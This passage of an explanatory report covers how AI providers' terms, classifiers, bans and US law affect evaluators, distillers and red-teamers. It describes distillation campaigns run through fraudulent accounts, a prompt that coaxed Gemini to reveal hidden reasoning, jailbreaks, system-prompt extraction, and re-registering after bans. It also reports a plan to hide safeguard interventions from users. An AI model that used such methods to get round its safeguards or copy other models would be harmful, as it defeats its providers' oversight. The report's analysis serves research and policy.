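Neither OpenAI's usage policies nor Anthropic's contain a general ban on publishing benchmark results. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* set the clearest limit. Unless Google agrees otherwise in writing, customers may use a preview product only for evaluation and testing, and may not disclose its output to a third party. Google exempts a list of models on its enterprise platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. Evaluators of products that aren't exempt cannot publish the replies, but they may be allowed to publish only the scores, because a score is arguably not an output.

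Clauses written for other purposes can also limit audits. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids either party to put the other's name on its website without written permission. This is presumably meant to prevent false claims of endorsement, but the wording also covers an audit report that names OpenAI. Anthropic's consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". An accurate report of a serious failure could cause such harm. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warned that limits on researchers' access can protect companies from bad publicity while harming the public.

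The table sets the clauses against the work they affect.

| Clause | Evaluators | Interpretability researchers | Red-teamers | Written exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Ambiguous: inferring which model an interface serves | Forbidden: recovering weights. Ambiguous: building a replica | Ambiguous: extracting a model's hidden instructions | OpenAI and Anthropic (consumer terms): where the law protects reverse engineering |
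| Automated extraction | Forbidden in OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat apps, allowed through the API | Same | Same | API access |
| Training on outputs | Allowed: reporting scores. Forbidden at OpenAI: supplying scores to train a substitute | Forbidden at Anthropic: training a replica. Ambiguous at OpenAI and Google | Forbidden at Anthropic: training an attack-writing model on Claude's replies | OpenAI: in-house classifiers and its own fine-tuning service. Anthropic: prior authorization |
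| Bypassing safeguards | Ambiguous at OpenAI: measuring refusals | Forbidden at OpenAI: getting hidden reasoning by a workaround | Forbidden: jailbreaking | OpenAI: approved partners. Anthropic: prior authorization. Google: discretionary |
| False identity, extra accounts | Forbidden: false registration details. Ambiguous: several accounts | Same | Forbidden at Anthropic: returning after a ban | None specific to research |
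| Limits on publication | Forbidden for some Google previews: publishing replies. Ambiguous: publishing scores | Forbidden for the same previews: releasing replies as data | Forbidden for the same previews: publishing jailbreak transcripts | Google: written permission and exempt models |

### One experiment under three sets of terms

Suppose a university group wants to know whether one model's habits can pass to another through text unrelated to those habits. The group buys API access in its own name, collects 10,000 replies from a closed model, and trains a small open model on them. It then checks whether the small model has picked up, for instance, the closed model's tendency to flatter people. The small model is far too weak to replace a commercial product, and the group wants to release it with the paper.

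Without prior authorization, this clearly breaches Anthropic's usage policy, regardless of the student model's size or the group's purpose. The Commercial Terms are less of a problem because the student model doesn't compete with Claude, although someone could argue that training a model to imitate Claude is an attempt to "duplicate the Services".

The group has a good defense under OpenAI's terms, because it doesn't intend the student as a substitute for a GPT model and the policy expressly permits research. The defense is weakest against the ban on "model extraction", since some definitions of that term include any imitation of a model's behavior. The group could avoid most of the risk by running the whole experiment inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with one OpenAI model as the teacher and another as the student. The Permitted Exception covers this, but the group could not then release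 the student's weights.

Google's API terms would probably allow the training itself, because the student model doesn't compete with Gemini. Whether the experiment violates the ban on replicating "any component" is harder to judge. If the broader ban in Google's general terms applies, the experiment is a breach. The exception for scientific work doesn't clearly help, because it is in the prohibited-use policy, which is separate from the API terms.

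The group might face fewer restrictions if it used a teacher model with published weights. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, released in 2024, lets people train other models on Llama's outputs if the name of any resulting model they distribute begins with "Llama". But the group would learn about Llama, and it may have wanted to study the closed models that millions of people use.

### Why the wording is so broad

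Providers write broad clauses because people can evade narrow ones. If a clause only forbade customers to train a rival chatbot on a model's replies, a laboratory could hire a contractor to collect the replies, have the model grade the rival's answers without copying any text, or collect replies labeled as evaluation and later use them for something else. OpenAI's November policy explicitly forbids each of these workarounds. OpenAI also gives the same safety reason as Anthropic, that copies may lack the original's safeguards.

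Distillers had set up fraudulent accounts through Anthropic's security research programs, so exempting universities would give them another way to get access. Broad wording also means the provider does not have to prove what happened on a customer's computers. If jailbreaking is itself a breach, the provider can act on evidence from its own logs.

Broad clauses mostly deter people who read and obey them. One more prohibition is unlikely to stop a laboratory that already breaks several terms by running thousands of fake accounts, but it may lead a graduate student whose university checks contracts to drop a harmless experiment. Broad clauses are easier to defend when the provider answers requests for authorization quickly. The ban on unsolicited safety testing is the hardest to defend because it does nothing to prevent copying.

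### What a breach can cost

The usual penalty is loss of the account. Anthropic may warn a customer, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access, on suspicion of a violation alone, and under its Commercial Terms it accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. OpenAI can close a chat user's account if it determines that the user broke its rules or could cause it "risk or harm", though the user can appeal.

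OpenAI gives business customers somewhat more protection. Its 2025 Services Agreement allows immediate suspension where necessary, but commits the company to reasonable efforts to give notice, and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. OpenAI can end the agreement for a breach only if the breach is material and the customer has not fixed it within 30 days. After the agreement ends, OpenAI may keep prompts and replies that broke the restrictions, which could include a red-teamer's questions about weapons. It may also share information about such prompts and replies where reasonably necessary to protect others.

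OpenAI could also seek damages. The Services Agreement normally rules out claims for lost profits, but not when the customer has reverse engineered the service, trained a competing model or bypassed safeguards. A separate cap limits most claims to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. A group that spent $2,000 on queries in that period would owe at most $2,000, unless an arbitrator found gross negligence or willful misconduct. A deliberate jailbreak might count as willful misconduct.

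Anthropic's consumer terms have no such cap for individuals. Users agree to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any breach or "alleged breach". The company would ordinarily still have to show that the breach caused a loss, which is difficult if the customer only trained a small model for a paper.

A breach of the terms can have other legal effects. Anthropic transfers its rights in outputs to chat users "subject to" compliance with its terms, so a user who breaches them may not own the outputs. A provider may also argue that the breach ended the user's permission to use the service, which matters under hacking law. A federal bill on model extraction also relies on providers' terms.

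### Whether a court would enforce the clauses

US courts generally enforce online agreements if the customer had clear notice of the terms and did something to accept them, such as clicking a button. OpenAI's API customers click such a button. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a laboratory that has no OpenAI account and finds a set of GPT replies on a public website is not bound by OpenAI's terms.

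Federal copyright law may make a clause restricting the copying of text unenforceable, even against a customer. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are really copyright claims under another name, and contract claims arise under state law. Model replies are writings, the kind of material copyright covers, but they are mostly unprotected because US copyright requires a human author. OpenAI also assigns whatever rights it has in the output to the customer. On this argument, a clause that stops the customer from copying those replies into a training set gives the provider control over copying that Congress did not grant.

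The usual argument for enforcing such terms is that a copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only those who agree to it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court accepted this argument and enforced a license restricting the use of a telephone database, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law preempted a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. A federal judge in California took a similar view in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about scraping public posts.

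The copyright argument mainly threatens the clauses on training. A customer's promise not to use a false name or bypass a filter concerns conduct on the provider's own system, and copyright gives nobody an equivalent right. A ban on competing also looks less like copyright than a ban on copying does, but ConductAtlas notes that it may conflict with antitrust law if a company uses it to shut out competitors.

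OpenAI and Anthropic concede in their consumer terms that some laws override their bans on reverse engineering. A 2009 European Union directive, for instance, lets lawful users of a program observe and test how it works, even if their contract forbids it. But the directive protects only people who have the right to use a copy of the program, and API customers never receive a copy.

Courts may have few chances to settle these questions. OpenAI's terms require private arbitration for most disputes, where a single arbitrator decides and the result sets no precedent. The company can still go to court for an order to stop "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services.

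## How providers detect extraction and act on it

Providers enforce their terms mostly through software, while the customer is still using the model. The software may examine one prompt, an account's whole history, or a group of accounts that seem to work together. Depending on what it finds, the provider may refuse a request, answer it with a weaker model, or close the account.

### Screening single prompts

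Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026, is a well-documented example of prompt-level screening. Anthropic's launch announcement described classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide from the same day, lists "extraction of the model's summarized thinking" instead of distillation. That is a much narrower target, since someone copying the model can also train on its answers.

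Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and stored memories. A researcher could therefore trigger a block by uploading a file of other people's attack prompts and asking the model to sort them.

Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* says the "reasoning_extraction" refusal is usually triggered by a scratchpad section that the model must fill in before it answers, or by a field named "reasoning" or "trace" in a structured reply. The wording can also be in a tool's description, where it is easy to overlook. Many evaluation scripts contain such instructions because models used to score better when they wrote out their working first, so an evaluator who reuses an old template can trigger the refusal without seeking the hidden reasoning. Anthropic still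 lets customers ask for a short explanation of an answer or the evidence behind it.

### Patterns and linked accounts

Anthropic gives an example of the harmless-looking prompts that distillers send, modeled on ones it had seen. The prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Many businesses might send such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

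To detect attacks spread over many requests, a provider has to keep old traffic for comparison. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all prompts and replies, even for business customers and on other companies' clouds. It says it will use the data only for safety purposes, such as finding these attacks. The policy led at least one independent tester to withhold its evaluations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have retained the foundation's secret test questions.

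Anthropic looks for shared payment details, shared network addresses and coordinated timing. It also exchanges technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Its announcement gives no thresholds or error rates for these methods, so outsiders can't tell how much evidence it requires before acting.

### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extraction. It counted over 16 million exchanges through their roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

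| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a scoring guide, and inoffensive rewordings of politically sensitive questions | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
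| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and coordinating tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the laboratories got around this through commercial resellers. These resellers run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

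Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in all three attributions and says that industry partners corroborated some of them. The evidence it describes would be strong, especially the metadata, but it published only one approximate prompt and no logs, so readers cannot check the rest. None of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

The totals also show why a simple limit on queries per account would work badly. Dividing the three counts by 24,000 gives an average of about 690 exchanges per account, far below the 9,600 queries an evaluator needs to measure one refusal rate to within a percentage point. Some accounts sent far more than the average, since Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through only hundreds of accounts. But a limit low enough to stop the average fraudulent account would also prevent the evaluator from completing that measurement.

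Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on February 12, 2026, describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini, which normally shows users only a summary of its reasoning. The prompts instructed Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. According to Android Authority, Google also blocked the associated accounts.

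Google does not say who ran this campaign. It attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies around the world and to "researchers seeking to clone proprietary logic", but does not say whether these researchers worked for companies or universities, or what they did with the answers. A careful study of Gemini's performance outside English would also need a broad set of reasoning questions in many languages. The instruction about the thinking content is better evidence of copying, although someone studying whether a model reasons in the user's language might also write it.

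OpenAI made its accusations the same day as Google, in a memo to US lawmakers. According to Just Security, the company told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) adds that the memo describes university research labs, as well as Chinese AI companies, using OpenAI's models in ways that would help them build competitors.

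Providers have reason not to accept a customer's own description of the work, because an attacker might describe it the same way an honest penetration tester would. Google found that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a testing tool while planning attacks on specific American targets.

### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

If distillers are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more innocent accounts than distiller accounts. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to distillers and 1,000 to independent evaluators. These numbers and the error rates in the table are hypothetical.

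| Group | Accounts | Share flagged | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Evaluators | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Everyone else | 998,900 | 0.1% | about 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 1,294 |

Only 7% of the flagged accounts belong to distillers. If the provider suspended every flagged account, it would suspend about two evaluators and ten ordinary customers for each distiller.

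Flagging fewer ordinary customers by mistake would make the classifier more precise, but it would not protect evaluators. If the classifier flagged 0.01% of ordinary customers instead of 0.1%, the total number of flagged accounts would fall to about 395 and the distillers' share would rise to 24%. The same 200 evaluators would still be flagged, and they would now make up just over half of the total.

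More distillers would have a similar effect. If they held 20,000 of the million accounts, as many as the reseller network Anthropic described, 94% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers, but each evaluator would still have a 20% chance of being flagged. A provider can therefore truthfully say that nearly all the accounts it suspends are fraudulent while it suspends a fifth of the evaluators.

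Evaluators benefit only from evidence that distinguishes them from distillers, and links between accounts can provide some. In the first example, suppose a second check looks for shared payment details and coordinated timing. It confirms 90% of the flagged distillers, 5% of the flagged evaluators and 1% of the other flagged accounts. About 106 accounts remain, and 81% of them belong to distillers. The provider misses nine or ten more distiller accounts but suspends ten evaluators instead of 200. Those ten may well have run a large test from several accounts on one university's credit card, which is how Khilar's simulated testers set off a monitor for coordinated copying.

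### Refused and rerouted requests

Providers can act on a suspicious request without closing the customer's account. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 through the API, the customer receives a normal response with no text and usually a label naming the category. The API doesn't report this as an error, so a script that checks only for errors will record a blank answer and probably mark it wrong.

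Anthropic charges for reading the prompt when it refuses a request because it involves biology, reasoning extraction or help with competing AI models, even if the model has written nothing. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that these categories had produced few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output. An evaluator measuring how often Fable 5 refuses biology questions therefore pays for every refusal.

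Instead of refusing a request, a provider can reroute it to a different, usually weaker model. At launch, Anthropic sent flagged requests in all three areas, including distillation, to Claude Opus 4.8. It promised to tell users whenever this happened and said rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic did not plan to tell users about a further safeguard, which covered requests for help with developing frontier language models. According to the system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, these interventions "will not be visible to the user" and would limit Claude's effectiveness without handing the request to another model (quoted in Willison, 2026). An evaluator testing Fable 5's skill at AI research could have recorded a poor result with no way of knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

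AI researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company promised to show users when it sent flagged requests of this kind to Opus 4.8, and to have the API give a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems.

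Under the current rules, Anthropic's apps notify users when the model changes and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. Flagged biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

API customers get a refusal unless they have asked for a fallback model. In the default fallback mode, a "reasoning_extraction" refusal still stands, because Anthropic recommends no fallback model for that category.

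These disclosures are enough for an evaluator who knows where to look. But when a customer has turned on fallback and a conversation has switched models, Anthropic may send later requests straight to the substitute for about an hour. Those replies lack the usual marker of a switch because no model refused those requests, so the evaluator has to check the model name recorded with each reply.

### What rerouting does to a score

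Suppose an evaluator tests a model that would answer 80% of the questions correctly, but the provider reroutes 40% of the questions to a model that would answer 50% correctly. If the rerouted questions are as hard as the rest, the evaluator records a score of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, which neither model would get on its own.

An evaluator who knows the share of rerouted questions and the weaker model's score can calculate the stronger model's score as (68 − 0.4 × 50) / 0.6 = 80. The calculation is impossible without the share. Even with it, the answer may be wrong because classifiers select questions by topic, and virology questions, for example, may be harder or easier than the rest of the test. Counting each rerouted question as a failure would give 48%. Leaving them out would give 80%, but on a test that may have lost most of its biology questions.

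The 68% figure is right for someone deciding whether to buy the product, because customers get the same mixture, but it doesn't measure how capable the stronger model is. Mistaking it for that measure is most serious in a test for dangerous abilities, where the classifiers are most likely to intervene and a low score looks reassuring.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from independent testers who ran into these problems with Fable 5. Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, Fable 5 fell to 94th place with 55.56%. Its overall score on the company's index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so readers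 who saw only the overall figures would have missed the problem.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index. It included those answers in Fable 5's score, which was the highest of any model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, tried to separate the two models' results. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the reply, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

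Anthropic's own results show the same effect. Its system card reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers send such work to Opus 4.8. An outsider who runs those tests therefore learns much about the classifiers but very little about Fable 5's hacking ability.

Scores can also change when the model has not. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for a time, then brought it back with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An evaluator comparing coding scores from before and after might have concluded that the model had become worse.

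Google says it has real-time defenses that "can degrade student model performance", meaning the performance of a model trained on Gemini's answers. It does not explain how they work or whether it tells the customer. If the defenses alter Gemini's answers, an evaluator whom Google has mistaken for a distiller would be grading altered answers, possibly without knowing it.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and earlier ones are in its *Platform Security* (2025) and an older edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). For the second half of 2025, the table uses Anthropic's figures as copied by the campaign site No AI Lockout in *Public Data*.

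| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Part of the increase may come from a change in what the company counts. The 2025 edition mentions only breaches of the usage policy, while the 2026 edition also mentions the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The reseller networks would also have added many accounts.

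The rise in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them, but it doesn't measure the error rate. Overturned bans equaled about 0.4% of all bans in the latest period, but only 3.5% of banned customers appealed. People who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal each ban, and some innocent customers presumably give up and open an account elsewhere. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal.

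The figures also don't include how many of the banned customers were evaluators or how many bans concerned distillation. Anthropic could count the distillation bans from its own records. OpenAI publishes even less. No AI Lockout found that, as of mid-2026, OpenAI reported government requests for data and reports of child abuse material but had no comparable table of bans and appeals.

### The television researcher

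A ban in October 2026 shows how a classifier can misclassify legitimate security work as abuse. A researcher who goes by log4j had used OpenAI's models to reverse engineer his own 2025 Samsung television. He said the set captured sound and screenshots for advertising, as Borja (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*. OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse" on October 23, two days after he published his work on the television. He lost access to about $500 in credit and said he had never used the service to look for vulnerabilities or write attack code.

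Other customers had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) traces the first reported ban to October 12 and describes a developer who received a warning after a security review of their own code. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) found Claude users whose requests to reverse engineer software had triggered safety checks. On October 26, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, its coding tool, and was fixing the problem.

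OpenAI restored log4j's account on November 3, after 11 days. In an email quoted by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the company apologized and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The email did not mention reverse engineering or explain what had gone wrong.

The case shows that a provider can ban a user for work it says it allows. It is not evidence of how well OpenAI detects distillation, because the research was on a television and the model was only a tool. Public dispute and press coverage also helped log4j, and a little-known evaluator with a deadline might wait longer than 11 days. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts it closed by mistake.

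Some researchers have started to leave the large providers. Matt Brown, a penetration tester quoted by VPNLab.io, is buying hardware to run open models himself because their rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". Switching to open models doesn't help researchers who study Claude or GPT.

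## Hacking, copyright and trade secret law applied to probing

A provider can sue a researcher as well as close their account, and in some cases federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The most important US statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers unauthorized access to computers; Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which covers breaking digital locks on copyrighted works; and the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which covers taking trade secrets by improper means. Congress passed all three before companies began selling access to large language models, and the best-known lawsuits over prompts ended before any court reached a final judgment.

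### Access without authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offense to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. The law covers practically any computer on the internet, and a model's reply is information, so a dispute over probing would mostly be about authorization. Companies can also sue under the CFAA, usually by showing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

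The leading case is *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction 6–3. It held that people exceed authorized access only when they enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren had access to the database, so his improper purpose did not matter.

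The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. For an API customer with a working key, the gate is up, even when she sends a question the provider dislikes. On this reading, a ban on training with outputs or on "unsolicited safety testing" limits what she may do with her access, so breaking it is a matter for contract law.

In a footnote, however, the Court declined to decide whether contracts can create gates or only technical barriers count. A provider could therefore argue that its terms close the whole service to safety testers. That argument would be hard to make in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court there held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA.

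Hacking law is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its model) somewhat resembles a closed file, because the company stores it and tries to stop the model from revealing it. A tester who tricks the model into repeating those instructions has arguably opened the file. But if she tricks the model into writing a recipe for a nerve agent, she hasn't obviously entered a forbidden area, because the model composes the recipe on request and it need not be stored on the provider's computers. A classifier that blocks the recipe controls what the model writes, so it is a stretch to call it a gate around part of the computer.

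### Breaking the terms to test for discrimination

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest precedent for an audit that breaches a website's terms. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex. They would create fake employers and fake job seekers, see how the sites ranked the job seekers, and then delete the accounts. The sites' terms forbade false information, so the researchers feared prosecution and sued the government before starting.

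A federal district court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case because it concluded that the researchers' plan was not a crime. The judge reasoned that ruling otherwise would let every website owner decide what counts as a crime by changing its terms of service. The researchers had also argued that banning their study would violate the First Amendment, but the court did not need to decide that.

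An auditor who registers with an AI provider under an invented name does much the same thing Wilson and Mislove planned to do. The decision gives her a good argument, but it comes from a trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere. It also concerned sites that accept nearly anyone who registers. Falsely claiming a qualification that the provider requires for a restricted service is riskier, and so is using a real person's credentials.

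### The Justice Department's promise

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people doing good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to promote the security or safety of that type of device or service, or of its users. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

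The department also ruled out prosecutions that rest only on a breach of a public website's terms. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, the method at issue in *Sandvig*.

A red-teamer who tests whether a model will leak other customers' data easily fits the definition. One who tests whether it will help with nerve agents probably fits too, at least if a court or prosecutor accepts a failed safeguard as a security flaw. A study of whether the model gives worse medical advice to women has a weaker claim, because it looks for bias rather than a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which campaigns for legal protection of such work, says existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or sexual imagery. According to the center, the Justice Department was considering protections in 2024 for people who disclose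 flaws in AI.

The policy guides federal prosecutors and gives nobody a right to enforce it. A provider can still use the CFAA to sue a researcher who fits the definition, state prosecutors can apply their own computer crime laws, and a later Justice Department can withdraw the policy.

### Returning after a ban

Power Ventures, the company Facebook sued, ran a website where people could manage several social networks in one place. It accessed Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter demanding that it stop and blocked its network address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Power had no authorization once it had received the letter and knew it was unwelcome. The court also counted the staff time Facebook spent investigating and responding, worth more than $5,000, as a loss.

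A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension is in a similar position. When she had only breached the terms, the provider still accepted her key. A suspension withdraws that permission from her in particular, usually in writing, and adds a technical barrier. Under the 2022 policy, too, a breach of contract does not automatically end authorization, but prosecutors will consider people unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked their access, for instance through an unambiguous letter that they received and understood.

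She would have some defenses. The Ninth Circuit noted that getting around a blocked address does not by itself make access unauthorized, because a blocked user may not know that anyone has revoked permission. An automated message that an account is "temporarily restricted" might not clearly forbid its owner to come back, though a letter from the provider's lawyers would.

Whether a service restricts access also matters. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company had kept copying public profiles after LinkedIn sent it a similar letter. The same appeals court thought the CFAA probably did not apply, because anyone could read the profiles without logging in. That reasoning might help a researcher who goes back to a chatbot that works without an account, but it helps much less with an API, which accepts only registered keys.

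Being wrongly suspended by the provider is not a defense, since owners can withdraw permission for bad reasons or by accident. If log4j had opened a second account during his 11-day ban, OpenAI's later apology might not have made that access authorized.

### Circumventing a digital lock

Section 1201 bans circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A plaintiff must therefore show a protected work, an effective access control and circumvention. The statute defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the control, without the copyright owner's authority.

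The terms "avoiding" and "bypassing" in section 1201 could describe a jailbreak in ordinary English, but several courts have read them more narrowly. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over prompts, cites some of these decisions. Courts in Massachusetts and Washington, D.C., have held that entering a valid username and password is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court declined to apply section 1201 to a measure that blocked one route to a work but left another open.

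In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that OpenAI had not violated section 1201 by crawling websites despite their robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated crawlers should not visit (Sookman, 2025). A crawler can ignore such a file without breaking through any technical barrier. An instruction in a provider's terms not to probe its model is even less like a technical barrier than a robots.txt file is.

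Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit requires a connection, which would help most testers because they rarely copy protected works, but the Ninth Circuit does not. A plaintiff can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a court counted every prompt in a batch of 1,000 jailbreaks as a separate act, the minimum award would be $200,000.

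### The 2024 petition on AI trustworthiness

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for another to cover "trustworthiness" research on generative AI. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024), they wanted to study harmful or undesirable outputs, including discriminatory and sexually explicit ones.

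Academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that lobbies for legal protection of security research, supported the exemption. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office in favor of protecting AI research. Trade groups for copyright owners opposed the exemption.

The Register advised against the proposed exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed. But she gave the researchers much of what they wanted by finding that section 1201 "does not inhibit" their research insofar as it used adversarial prompts and fine-tuning to get around a model's safeguards. As Pathway summarizes the reasoning, an adversarial prompt is technologically indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Both are text typed into the same box, and the tester never touches the software that controls access.

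The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives a similar account and adds that the Office did not consider it circumvention to create a new account after a ban or to get around a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a customer can send in a given time. The reasoning about prompts extends to both practices, because a suspended researcher who registers again uses the ordinary sign-up page, and a rate limit controls how fast she gets replies from a service already open to her.

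The Office was interpreting only section 1201, so its view of new accounts gives no protection under the CFAA. That view also does not bind courts. Judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but if one disagrees, the researcher has no exemption to rely on. This seems to be why the Center welcomed the explanation but still called the lack of an exemption bad news.

Some kinds of probing still carry legal risk. Decrypting a Claude model's encrypted reasoning without permission would fit the statute's definition of circumvention almost word for word. But the statute protects only copyrighted works, and a model's reasoning, like its replies, probably isn't copyrighted. Breaking into an encrypted file of the provider's code would be a much clearer violation.

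The next three-year rulemaking has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for new exemptions were due on August 24, 2026. The Office published its proposed rule on October 28 and grouped the petitions into ten classes, with first comments due on December 7 and the last on March 22, 2027. Its overview does not list the classes, so it is unclear whether anyone petitioned for AI testing this time. If nobody did, researchers who want an exemption will have to wait for the following cycle.

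The older exemption, for good-faith security research, seems likely to be renewed. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), and the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Secrets and reverse engineering

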